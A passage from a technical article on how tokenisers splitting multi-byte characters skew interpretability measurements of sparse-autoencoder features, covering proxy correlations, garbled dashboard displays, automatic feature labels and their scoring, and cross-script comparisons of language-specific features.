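| Feature fires on other tokens | 0 | 40 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The feature and the text are the same in both columns. With the first proxy, the feature seems to miss much of the Arabic, and with the second it seems to respond to things that aren't Arabic. An analyst might look for different explanations of the two results, although both come from the same 40 characters.

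If the tokeniser splits a share q of the characters into k tokens each, the two numbers are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{1 + q(k-1)}, \qquad \text{precision} = 1 - q .$$

When every character takes two tokens, recall with the first proxy falls to 0.50, and precision with the second proxy falls to zero because it no longer marks anything.

The example gives each unsplit character its own token, but real tokenisers often put several letters in one token. Suppose the 60 unsplit characters take only 20 tokens, with three letters in each, while the other 40 still take 80. The feature then fires on 60 of the 100 tokens, the ones that end a character. Recall with the first proxy drops from 0.71 to 0.60, and precision with the second drops from 0.60 to 0.33. The tokeniser still splits 40% of the characters, but those characters now account for 80% of the tokens. A low split rate can therefore have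 a large effect on the scores if common words are single tokens.

Measuring only precision would completely hide the problem with the first proxy. Templeton and colleagues moved toward this approach in their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They point out that comparing a feature with a fixed set of tokens, as with Arabic script or DNA, doesn't generalise to more abstract features, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it. These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the feature fires, and they exclude tokens on which it doesn't fire, such as D8.

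### The effect on correlation

The correlation for the first proxy takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the proxy's base rate, meaning the share of all tokens that it marks, and let r be recall. The feature fires only on marked tokens, and on a share r of them, so

$$P(S) = p, \qquad P(F) = rp, \qquad P(F \text{ and } S) = rp .$$

The numerator of the correlation is rp − rp·p, or rp(1 − p). Dividing by the square root gives

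$$\rho = \frac{rp(1-p)}{\sqrt{rp(1-rp)\;p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-p)}{1-rp}} .$$

For a rare script, p is close to zero and the correlation is roughly the square root of recall. If a feature responds exactly once to every character and the tokeniser splits each character into two tokens, recall is 1/2 and the correlation is about 0.71. With three tokens per character, as can happen with Chinese or Devanagari, recall is 1/3 and the correlation is about 0.58.

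This is also the highest correlation with the proxy that a feature can have if it fires that often. *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* explains that the rates of two yes-or-no variables set an upper limit on their correlation, and that this limit may be less than 1. A feature that fires once per character fires less often than the proxy marks a token, so their correlation can't reach 1 however well the feature detects the script.

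The choice of test text matters too. With the same feature and the same recall, the correlation falls as the script becomes more common:

| Share of tokens in the script | 40% of characters split in two | All split in two | All split in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

In a mixed web corpus, most of the correlation comes from the feature staying off in text that obviously isn't Arabic. A corpus that is 90% Arabic has little such text, so the missed first tokens lower the correlation much more. Testing A/1/3450 on Arabic news articles could therefore give a far lower correlation than testing it on the Pile, even if the feature behaves the same way in both.

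Other measures react differently. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of tokens where the feature fires and the proxy marks the token, divided by the number where at least one of these happens. In this example it equals recall, so it stays at 0.50 for characters split in two, whatever the corpus. *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients* finds a correlation of 0.97 between the Jaccard and Pearson coefficients when both variables have a base rate of 0.1, but 0.77 when the rates are 0.1 and 0.5. Scores that use different measures therefore aren't directly comparable, even for the same feature.

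The cruder proxy marks only tokens on which the feature fires, but not all of them, so the formula uses precision instead of recall and the feature's firing rate instead of p. In the example, the correlation for a rare script is about √0.60, or 0.77.

### What the measured correlations can show

Bricken and colleagues report correlations between features and proxies for four contexts. Two involve scripts whose letters can be split into several tokens. The other two, DNA and base64 strings, use only single-byte characters, which no tokeniser can split.

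| Context | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Can its characters be split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | No |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | No |

The 0.74 for Arabic is close to the 0.71 that the formula gives when every character is split in two, but this doesn't show that splitting explains the whole gap. Base64 has the lowest correlation of the four for reasons unrelated to splitting. Bricken and colleagues think the base64 proxy is mostly too broad. For example, it also marks hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.

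The DNA proxy, by contrast, is too strict. It allows only the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejects the space in "TGG AGT", while the feature correctly treats the whole string as DNA. In all but two of the sampled disagreements between the feature and the proxy, the feature was active on DNA that the proxy excluded. A correlation below 1 may therefore reflect the proxy's errors more than the feature's.

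The script proxies are similarly too narrow, because they count characters shared with other scripts as non-Arabic or non-Hebrew. A full stop after an Arabic sentence scores −16.4, and scoring longer strings that end there doesn't help, because they all contain the full stop. If the feature fires on the full stop, that activation counts against the feature's precision. For Hebrew, Bricken and colleagues found that many of the strong activations outside the script's own Unicode blocks were on spaces and punctuation. Most Hebrew punctuation has no code points of its own in the Unicode Standard, which uses the Latin marks instead. Arabic has some of its own, such as the comma U+060C, which may explain a little of the difference between the two scripts.

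Splitting doesn't explain some of the missed Arabic tokens either. For example, another feature fires on the prefix ال ("al-"), which consists of two complete letters.

A feature's activations also vary in strength, and the derivation above left this out by treating them as yes or no. Let c be the standard deviation of the activations divided by their mean, counting only the tokens where the feature fires. For a rare script and a feature that never fires outside it, the correlation with a yes-or-no proxy is approximately

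$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\frac{r}{1 + c^2}} .$$

If r is 1 and c is 0.9, the correlation is 0.74. A feature that fired on every Arabic token, including first tokens, could therefore get the same score as A/1/3450 just because its activations varied in strength. False alarms also lower the correlation, although weak ones lower it less, and most of A/1/3450's errors occur at low activations.

The measured correlations set a lower limit on recall, because ρ² can't be larger than the recall r in the formula, and allowing for false alarms only makes it smaller. Bricken and colleagues computed the Arabic correlation with the proxy "thresholded at 0". If this means that they treated every positive score as a yes, then recall was at least 0.74², or 55%, and A/1/3450 missed at most 45% of the tokens that the proxy marked. That 45% includes all misses, whether they are first tokens, the prefix "al-", stray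 bytes from other scripts or anything else. The limit also rules out the case where every Arabic character takes two tokens, since the feature would then miss half of them. The correlation covers 40 million tokens, of which roughly 52,000 would be in Arabic script, so chance is unlikely to have changed it much.

For Hebrew, the same calculation only shows that recall was at least 30%. But a Hebrew letter has two bytes, so it splits into at most two tokens. If the feature fired equally strongly on the last token of every letter and nowhere else, its correlation with an accurate proxy would be at least 0.71. The measured correlation was 0.55, so something other than splitting must be lowering it, such as punctuation, uneven activations or errors in the proxy.

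Measuring how much of the gap comes from splitting would require sorting the missed tokens into first tokens, complete characters and stray bytes, and counting each group. Bricken and colleagues don't report these counts, so that share remains unknown for both scripts.

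## What displays and automatic labels show

A token that holds only part of a character has no proper printed form. Software usually either decodes the token by itself, which gives the symbol �, or prints the stand-in symbols that some tokenisers use for bytes, which gives strings such as âĢĵ. The text then looks damaged even though the original is fine. People and language models have both written feature descriptions that are really about this apparent damage.

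### Decoding one token at a time

The symbol � is the Unicode replacement character, U+FFFD. When a decoder meets bytes that aren't valid UTF-8, it can stop with an error, drop the bytes or replace them with �. Firestone and colleagues report that deployed tokenisers replace them. A tool that decodes the bytes D8 and AB separately therefore prints � twice, although together they encode ث.

They also prove a general result about this. Let D be the step that turns bytes into text. If a vocabulary contains partial tokens, there are sequences x and y for which

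$$D(xy) \neq D(x)\,D(y) .$$

Decoding tokens separately and joining the results can thus give a different text from decoding the whole sequence. The letter अ, which cl100k_base splits into two tokens, is enough to show it:

```
decode(E0 A4 85)              →  अ
decode(E0 A4) + decode(85)    →  ��
```

Decoding each token separately is safe when every token boundary falls between characters. The Serbian phrase Град градила ("the city was built") displays correctly under Qwen3's vocabulary because each token in it holds only whole characters. A developer who tests a display only on English and Serbian could easily miss the bug.

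When a tool prints ��, readers can't tell from the screen whether the letter was अ, ث or one of thousands of others. The text itself can also contain a �, left by a program that corrupted it earlier. That � is a valid character with its own UTF-8 bytes, EF BF BD, but on screen it looks the same as part of a split letter.

Software that serves chatbots had the same problem when it decoded each token as it arrived. Firestone and colleagues describe the bug in several widely used systems, including vLLM and SGLang. The usual fix is to hold text back until the newest character is complete, so the program prints nothing after E0 A4 and prints अ after 85. This works for a chatbot because its reader only needs the text. A feature display also has to show the activation at E0 A4, so it must print something for that token.

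When a token's text appears as �, its number in the vocabulary still identifies it. One text window in a dashboard by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, starts with � and continues "t rest on its laurels". The dashboard lists the � as token 247, which in GPT-2's vocabulary is the byte 99, the last byte of the curly apostrophe ’ (E2 80 99). The original text almost certainly had a word like "can’t" or "didn’t", and the window started in the middle of the apostrophe.

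### GPT-2's byte symbols

The other way of printing a partial token goes back to a practical problem with GPT-2. Its vocabulary file had to be valid UTF-8, but some of its tokens weren't. The developers therefore gave every byte a printable stand-in:

| Bytes | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| 21 to 7E, A1 to AC, AE to FF | The character whose code point is the same number |
| The other 68 bytes, in order | U+0100 to U+0143 |

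The second row includes the bytes 80 to A0, whose stand-ins are U+0122 to U+0142. For these, subtracting A2 (in hexadecimal) from the code point gives the byte. That is all one needs to decode âĢĵ:

| Symbol | Code point | Step | Byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| â | U+00E2 | Same number | E2 |
| Ģ | U+0122 | 122 − A2 | 80 |
| ĵ | U+0135 | 135 − A2 | 93 |

The bytes E2 80 93 encode one character. The lead byte contributes the bits 0010, and the continuation bytes contribute 000000 and 010011. Together they make 0010000000010011, which is 2013 in hexadecimal, and U+2013 is the en dash (–).

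Unlike �, these symbols keep all the information, since each byte has its own. But many of them are also real letters or punctuation marks, so a reader who doesn't know the table will take them at face value:

| Symbol | What it looks like | Byte | What the byte does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ø | A Danish letter | D8 | Starts 64 code points in the Arabic block |
| × | A multiplication sign | D7 | Starts every Hebrew letter |
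| ë | An Albanian letter | EB | Starts 4,096 Korean syllables |
| « | A quotation mark | AB | Ends ث, among others |
| Ļ | A Latvian letter | 99 | Ends ’, among others |
| Ġ | A Maltese letter | 20 | Is a space |

A character displayed as several byte symbols can still be a single token. For example, Qwen3's vocabulary file stores the Cyrillic letter Г as Ðĵ, which looks garbled but is one token.

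### What the analyst sees

The Tamil word கண் ("eye") shows what both displays do to a perfectly regular feature. Suppose again that the tokeniser splits each of its three characters in two, and that a feature fires on every last token:

| Token | Decoded alone | Byte symbols | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 AE | � | à® | off |
| 95 | � | ķ | on |
| E0 AE | � | à® | off |
| A3 | � | £ | on |
| E0 AF | � | à¯ | off |
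| 8D | � | į | on |

The feature fires exactly once per Tamil character, but neither separate decoding nor byte symbols make this visible. With separate decoding, the display highlights every second symbol in a row of six identical ones, which naturally suggests that the feature is noisy or fires at random. With byte symbols, the feature seems to fire on ķ, £ and į, which have nothing in common.

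Many dashboards have the same problem when they list the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly. For this feature, the list would be �, �, �, which could be one token three times or three different tokens. If the tool also groups entries by their printed text, it merges them into one row, and a broad script feature looks like a single-token feature.

Dashboards also tend to show short windows of text that start and end at token boundaries, which can fall in the middle of a character. One Neuronpedia feature fires on the token âĢ, which represents the bytes E2 80. Four of its eight strongest examples start with the last byte of a character whose earlier bytes were cut off, as in "Ŀ filled with", where Ŀ is the last byte of a closing quotation mark. A reader could easily conclude that the feature detects corrupted web pages.

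This feature is labelled "instances of a specific typographical symbol or character". It fires on a token made of the bytes E2 80, which begin 64 code points, including curly quotation marks, dashes and the zero-width joiner, an invisible character that affects how neighbouring letters join. Three of the eight windows contain only zero-width joiners between ordinary letters, and the others contain curly quotation marks or apostrophes. The label therefore describes how the token is displayed, not the characters in the text.

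### How a language model writes a label

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which researchers first used on single neurons in 2023. A program records a feature's activation at every token of some texts. It then gives the tokens and activations to a language model in a prompt, and the model writes a short description, called the automatic label, such as "freedom-related terms".

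*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a typical set-up. A program took 64-token fragments of web text and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. It then passed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations.

If the program decodes each partial token separately when writing the prompt, the Tamil word becomes � 0, � 10, � 0, � 10, � 0, � 10. Identical symbols have different activations, so no description of the visible symbols can fit the numbers. If the program uses byte symbols instead, the labeller can interpret the numbers only if it recognises that ķ represents a byte. Complete letters nearby may still reveal the script, so the labeller can sometimes guess "Tamil", but it can't tell from the � symbols that the feature fires on the last token of each character.

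Another objection to the procedure, from Cho, Yang and colleagues, is that language models handle long lists of numbers badly. Their alternative leaves out the numbers but still starts by collecting individual tokens that activate the feature strongly, so it would also need a way to print tokens that contain only part of a character.

### Labels on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia publishes each label with the name of the model that wrote it. The labels below come from GPT-3.5 Turbo (released in 2023), GPT-4o mini (2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025). The last column lists the tokens that each feature promotes most, translated from byte symbols. Promoted tokens are only indirect evidence of where a feature fires.

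| Feature | Model | Label, or part of it | Labeller | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia 7883 | GPT-2 small | phrases containing the characters "âĢĵ" | GPT-3.5 Turbo | En dash |
| Neuronpedia 9528 | GPT-2 small | "possibly indicating an issue with character encoding or decoding" | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arabic letters, D8, D9 |
| The same | GPT-2 small | "Arabic characters" | GPT-4o mini | The same |
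| Neuronpedia 7800 | GPT-2 small | "Hebrew text" | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arabic letters, D8, D9 |
| Neuronpedia 3696 | GPT-2 small | "a specific emphasis on the character 'ë'" | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Continuation bytes |
| Neuronpedia 4605 | GPT-2 small | "a specific character or placeholder symbol" | GPT-4o mini | Continuation bytes |
| Neuronpedia 126592 | Llama 3.1 8B | "the presence of non-English characters or encoding issues" | GPT-4o mini | No clear pattern |
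| Neuronpedia 74679 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | � | Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear pattern |

These are hand-picked illustrations, so they can't show how common such labels are.

The first label belongs to a feature that probably just responds to the en dash, which GPT-2 represents as one token, not several. That token has the feature's highest logit weight, 3.07, and the SAE was trained on vectors from before the first layer, which depend only on the current token and its position. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have received the dash as byte symbols and copied them into the label. A search of the catalogue for "dash" would miss the feature.

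Feature 9528's promoted tokens match those of A/1/3450, the Arabic feature in the one-layer model. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it as a possible encoding problem, while GPT-4o mini labelled it as Arabic. Neuronpedia lists the same labelling method for both, so the difference probably comes from the labelling model. The "Hebrew text" label on feature 7800 is a more serious error because it looks sensible and gives an analyst no reason to check it. All ten of the feature's most promoted tokens are Arabic letters or parts of them, and none is D7, the first byte of Hebrew letters.

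The label for feature 3696 is quite informative once decoded. It contains ë and ïķ, which stand for the bytes EB and EF 95. Both can only begin a character. EB starts Korean syllables, and EF 95 starts code points that Unicode leaves free for private use, such as icons in special fonts. The ten tokens that the feature promotes most are all continuation bytes. The feature, which comes from a twelve-layer model, therefore looks like a first-token feature, similar to A/1/3399 but for other scripts. GPT-4o mini's label for it, "specific characters or glyphs used in a non-standard encoding or script", sounds more sensible but omits the bytes that suggest this.

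The ten tokens that feature 4605 promotes most are also all continuation bytes, as are nine of the top ten for another feature, which GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "unintelligible characters" on Neuronpedia. Together with feature 9528, these two features suggest that GPT-2 small has features for both positions. However, logit weights are less reliable in the middle layers of a model, and someone would still have to check where these features fire.

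The promoted tokens for the Llama 3.1 8B feature in the table include "bigint", "Clan" and pieces of Russian words, all with weights of about 0.06. The label lists non-English characters and encoding issues as alternatives, and the published weights don't show which is correct.

### When the text really is damaged

Some labels about encoding problems are at least partly right. Neuronpedia has a feature labelled as responding to special characters "often associated with encoding issues". It fires on â, and its strongest example contains the years 1951 and 1980 separated by the characters â, € and “. A program produces these characters when it reads the bytes of an en dash, E2 80 93, as Windows-1252, an older encoding with one byte per character. The web page was already damaged before any tokeniser processed it.

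The token the feature promotes most is €, which follows â in such text. But the feature also fires on the â in "România", where the letter is correct Romanian, so the label covers only some of its behaviour.

The two kinds of garbling are easy to tell apart. An en dash damaged by Windows-1252 contains a euro sign, because that encoding has € at byte 0x80, where GPT-2's table has Ģ. So âĢĵ in a label indicates that the display caused the garbling, while â followed by € in the decoded text indicates that the web page's text was already damaged.

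People make the same mistakes as language models. Users of Neuronpedia described one entry as "question mark" and "broken or corrupted punctuation", probably because � is a question mark inside a diamond. Another user worked out from the surrounding words what the symbols stood for and wrote "Characters other than ' in places where a possessive apostrophe should be".

### How labels are scored

Scoring the labels could in principle reveal these mistakes, but that depends on what the scoring model is given. In the original method, called simulation, a second model receives the label and some text and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used GPT-3.5 as the simulator and scored each feature on only 640 tokens. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used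 Google's Gemini Flash both to write the labels and to simulate the activations, for 1,000 features per SAE.

Simulation has the same weakness as the Arabic proxy. If a feature fires only on the last token of each Tamil character, a simulator given the correct label "Tamil script" would predict activity on the first tokens too, which lowers the correlation. A more precise label, "last token of each Tamil character", wouldn't help if the first and last tokens both appear as �, because the simulator couldn't tell them apart.

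In newer methods, the judge has a simpler task. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses two of these methods, each with 50 activating and 50 non-activating examples. In detection scoring, the judge reads a whole sentence and decides whether any token in it activates the feature. In fuzzing, the judge decides this only for highlighted words.

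| Method | The judge predicts | Likely effect of split characters |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation at each token | A correct script label loses points on first tokens |
| Detection | Whether a sentence contains any activation | Little effect if the tool decodes the whole sentence at once |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted part activates the feature | Highlighting part of a character can turn it into � |

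These effects follow from how the methods work, and no study appears to have measured them. Detection is the safest of the three, and it would also penalise a label such as "encoding issues", because the judge would see clean Tamil and answer no. But it can't distinguish a first-token feature from a last-token feature, because both fire in the same sentences. The label "Tamil script" would get a good score for either.

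Scoring is also expensive. Labelling and scoring 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B cost about $50, of which $45 went on scoring. On Neuronpedia, the labels "âĢĵ" and "unintelligible characters" both have the note "No Scores".

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter form of detection on GPT-2 features. A Qwen model and a Mistral model write labels and test each other's. The score is the probability that the judge rates a random activating excerpt above a random inactive one. A harder version takes the inactive excerpts from texts where a feature with a similar direction fires. This could expose a label that is too broad, such as "non-English characters", but the judge still rates whole excerpts, so it can't check which half of a character activates the feature.

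Some recent prompts rely more heavily on single tokens. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a judge decides whether a feature has one clear meaning, using the marked piece of text, where the feature activates most strongly, as the main evidence. The prompt tells the judge to reject features whose marked pieces have unrelated meanings and to be wary of vague descriptions. A good Arabic feature could fail this test because the tool printed the marked piece as � or «.

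### Newer labellers and displays

Neuronpedia now has buttons for switching between raw tokens and formatted text. Its default labeller is Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model. Newer labellers seem less likely to attribute features to encoding problems, though their descriptions can be vague. For the Llama feature that Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled "�", OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it detects "non-ASCII or otherwise unusual Unicode characters". On Neuronpedia, GPT-5 described a GPT-2 neuron as responding to accented letters, special symbols, foreign scripts or "encoded strings".

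Features of byte-fallback models also get vague labels. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled a feature of Gemma 3 27B "non-latin characters", which would fit Tamil, Arabic and Chinese equally well. The label may accurately describe a broad feature, or the labeller may have failed to identify the script.

Estimating an error rate would require comparing features that fire mostly on partial tokens with features that fire on complete characters from the same scripts, using the same labeller and judge for both. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether labels hold across languages and scripts. This is a related but different question, because a label can fail in another script even when every character is a single token.

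## Comparing features across scripts

Researchers decide whether a feature belongs to one language or several by comparing how often it fires in each, usually by counting tokens. If a tokeniser uses one token per character in one script and two in another, a feature that treats both scripts identically will have different numbers for the two scripts.

### One feature, two firing rates

For example, 100 characters of text might be 100 tokens in script A, where each character is one token, and 200 tokens in script B, where each character is split into two. A feature fires once per character in both scripts, with an activation of 6. In script B, it fires on the second token of each character.

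| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 200 |
| Tokens on which the feature fires | 100 | 100 |
| Firing rate per token | 100% | 50% |
| Firings per character | 1 | 1 |
| Mean activation over all tokens | 6 | 3 |
| Sum of activations | 600 | 600 |

The firing rate halves although the feature's behaviour per character is the same. In general,

$$\text{firing rate} = \frac{\text{firings per character}}{\text{tokens per character}} ,$$

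so a difference in firing rates can come from the feature or from the tokeniser. Recall is distorted in the same way when splitting adds tokens on which the feature stays off.

Equal rates can mislead too. A feature that fires on every token has a rate of 100% in both scripts, but it fires twice per character in script B.

Averaging over a sentence has the same problem, as the mean of 3 shows. Summing the activations works for this feature but fails for the one that fires on every token, because its sum doubles in script B. Taking the highest activation avoids the dilution, but a longer sequence is more likely to contain a stray high value. Some studies use only the activation on the last token of the sentence, which also avoids dilution but ignores the feature's activations on earlier tokens.

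Splitting words into several tokens has the same effect even when every character stays whole. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* gives the number of tokens per word for 300 translated sentences, split by the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The last column shows the firing rate of a hypothetical feature that fires once per word.

| Text | Tokens per word | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
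| English | 1.24 | 81% |
| Russian | 1.88 | 53% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 1.98 | 51% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 2.26 | 44% |

Judging by the rates alone, an analyst would probably call this an English feature.

### Selecting language-specific features

A method called SAE-LAPE depends directly on such rates. LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy, a measure that other researchers had developed for neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adapts it to SAE features and applies it to Llama 3.2 1B, with 1,000 to 3,000 examples in each of 15 languages. The selection works as follows:

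1. For each feature and each language k, calculate p_k, the share of tokens on which the feature fires.
2. Keep features that, in at least one language, fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples.
3. Assign a feature to every language where p_k is at least half of its highest value in any language.
4. Call the feature language-specific if only one language remains.

The entropy measures how evenly a feature's firing is spread over the languages. After dividing the rates by their total to get p′_k, it is

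$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k ,$$

and a low value means that the feature fires mostly in a few languages.

Suppose a feature fires on 15% of characters in each of two languages. With one token per character, its rate in the first language is 15%. If the second language uses two tokens per character, the rate there is 7.5%, which is exactly half, so step 3 still assigns the feature to both. With three tokens per character, the rate is 5%, and step 3 classifies the feature as specific to the first language. Its entropy falls from 0.69, the value for two equal rates, to 0.56. The requirement to fire in 98% of examples is less sensitive to splitting, since one firing per example is enough.

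Features that fire on the first token of a split character could cause the opposite error. Such a feature might fire on half of all tokens in a script whose characters are all split in two, and it would never fire in unsplit scripts. SAE-LAPE would select it as language-specific, although it responds to how the tokeniser splits that script's characters. This could happen in Llama 3.2, which uses the Llama 3 tokeniser and therefore splits a fair share of multi-byte characters.

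The method found 540 language-specific features among about two million, mostly in the middle and late layers. According to an appendix, the tokeniser's incomplete coverage particularly affects languages such as Korean, Japanese and Chinese, but the formula for p_k does not correct for it. It is unknown how many of the 540 features would still count as language-specific after such a correction.

Two results are good evidence that the features are more than a counting artefact. Suppressing the features for one language mainly made the model worse at predicting that language. Counting how often each language's features fired also identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. Within a single text, the number of tokens is the same for every candidate language, so this number doesn't bias the result toward any of them. But in a text that mixes languages,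 passages with more tokens per character contribute more to the counts.

The prediction results use perplexity, which is an average over tokens. Before any intervention, Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 40.1 on English and 9.9 on Hindi, where lower is better. The Hindi figure is probably lower because the Hindi text has more tokens, many of them easy to predict, such as the later pieces of a word or character. English dominates the training data, so the model is very unlikely to be four times better at Hindi.

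Splitting characters into several tokens also affects the size of perplexity changes. If an intervention adds D to the total loss on a text of N tokens, it multiplies perplexity by e^(D/N). An added loss of 20 raises perplexity by a factor of 2.2 when a sentence has 25 tokens, but by 1.5 when it has 50. Perplexity changes can therefore show which intervention harms predictions on a Hindi text most, but they can't reliably show whether an intervention does more harm in Hindi than in English.

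### Rewriting text in Latin letters

A feature that fires mostly on Hindi might respond to the language or to its script, Devanagari. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by romanising text (rewriting it in Latin letters). They took matching sentences in eleven languages and used software to romanise the non-Latin ones, once with diacritics and once without. Then they selected language-specific features separately for each version and compared the sets. They did the same for individual neurons.

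They measured overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, applied to sets of features. The overlap was typically below 0.3 between native and romanised text, and close to zero between romanised text and English. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the features much less, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean. The main results are for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and the pattern held in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

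Verma and colleagues conclude that these features and neurons depend mainly on script. But romanisation also replaces nearly all the tokens, while shuffling keeps nearly all of them. We would therefore expect the same difference between the two tests if the features depended on particular tokens.

In response to this objection, Verma and colleagues accept that different scripts start with different token vectors, but point out that the overlap remains low in the middle layers, by which point the model could have made their representations more similar. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between neurons peaks at only about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16, and the overlap between SAE features is low in every layer.

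This is a good answer to the claim that the difference exists only at the input, but it doesn't address the counting problem. Features are selected by their firing rates per token in every layer, so if romanisation changes the number of tokens per word, a feature's rate can cross a threshold in the middle layers as easily as in the first ones.

Verma and colleagues' thresholds make this more likely. They assign an SAE feature to a language only if its firing rate in that language is at least 80% of its highest rate in any language, compared with 50% in the original SAE-LAPE experiments. Under the 80% rule, the hypothetical feature that fires once per word would be assigned to English alone, because only English would reach the 65% cut-off. Under the 50% rule, it would be assigned to English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The firing rates in this example come from Gemma 3's tokeniser,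 which they did not use, so the example only illustrates the risk.

Counting how often a feature fires per character would not solve the problem either. The Devanagari letter क is one character, while its romanised form, "ka", is two, so a feature that fired once per character would fire twice as often for the same syllable after romanisation.

Their interventions avoid the counting problem by comparing the same tokens before and after. In Llama 3 8B, they replaced the activity of neurons selected only for native-script Hindi with its average on English text, which multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.7. Doing the same to neurons selected for both native and romanised Hindi multiplied it by only 1.06. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the native-only neurons reduced perplexity to 0.31 times its original value, because the model often switched to English. These neurons clearly affect how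 the model writes Hindi, but they could do so by representing either the script as a whole or particular Devanagari tokens.

Another possible explanation for the low overlap is that romanised text is unfamiliar to the models. Verma and colleagues argue that a lack of training data is not the cause, because the larger models translated romanised text fairly well. But a model can often cope with a form of text that it has rarely seen. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* criticises romanisation tests because most romanised text is artificial, so romanising a text changes its familiarity as well as its script.

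### Serbian in two scripts

Serbian is a better test case because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic. Software can convert a sentence from one script to the other letter by letter without changing the wording. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, did this for 30 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token in five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and compared the sets.

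| Comparison | Mean Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in the two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase in the same Serbian script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase in different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences in the two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

On average, changing the script made slightly less difference than changing the wording, but this depended on the size of the model. In the smallest model, the overlap was 0.50 between scripts and about 0.61 between paraphrases. In the largest, it was 0.65 between scripts and about 0.50 between paraphrases.

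The two scripts use different tokens for letters but the same token for a full stop, although Karne describes them as having no tokens in common. The full stop is often the last token in a sentence, and sharing it could raise the overlap. Unrelated sentences often end with one too, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.28 is more informative than 0.58 alone.

Karne also compared token counts. The two versions of a sentence differed by only one or two tokens on average, and this difference had no clear relationship with feature overlap (r = 0.055, p = 0.188). Karne takes this to rule out tokenisation as an explanation. However, the sentences were only 7 to 13 words long and the differences in token count were small, so there was little variation to test.

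*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a larger study also by Karne, repeats the comparison with 300 professionally translated sentences. Across all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, the mean overlap was 0.73 between Serbian scripts, 0.63 between English paraphrases, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between Serbian scripts was 0.48, so the Gemma result doesn't fully carry over to other models and SAEs.

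These longer sentences average 45.0 tokens in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin, and individual pairs range from 3 fewer tokens in Cyrillic to 19 more. Pairs with a bigger difference had slightly less feature overlap (r = −0.172, p = 0.003), but the difference accounts for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. The paper calls this negligible and concludes that tokenisation doesn't drive the results.

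The correlation shows that differences between sentences in the number of extra tokens matter little. It can't detect an effect that is the same in every pair, such as the effect of simply having different word pieces. The features also come from the last token only, so the test doesn't measure firing rates over a whole sentence.

The high overlap for Serbian is consistent with the low overlap that Verma and colleagues found. Karne compared all the features active at one position, while Verma and colleagues compared only features that fire much more in some languages than in others. That selection leaves out most of the features two scripts would share.

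Gemma 3's tokeniser keeps ordinary Cyrillic letters whole, so the two Serbian experiments don't test split characters either. Words may have more tokens in Cyrillic, but those tokens still consist of complete letters. The results therefore can't show whether features would overlap as much in a script whose letters are split between tokens.

### Labels that hold in one script and fail in another

The same paper tests whether a feature's automatic label predicts where it fires in other languages. It uses Gemma 3 27B features that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels describe a topic, such as "musical instruments". If the label is right, the feature should also fire on the Serbian translation. The miss rate is the share of cases where it doesn't.

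| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
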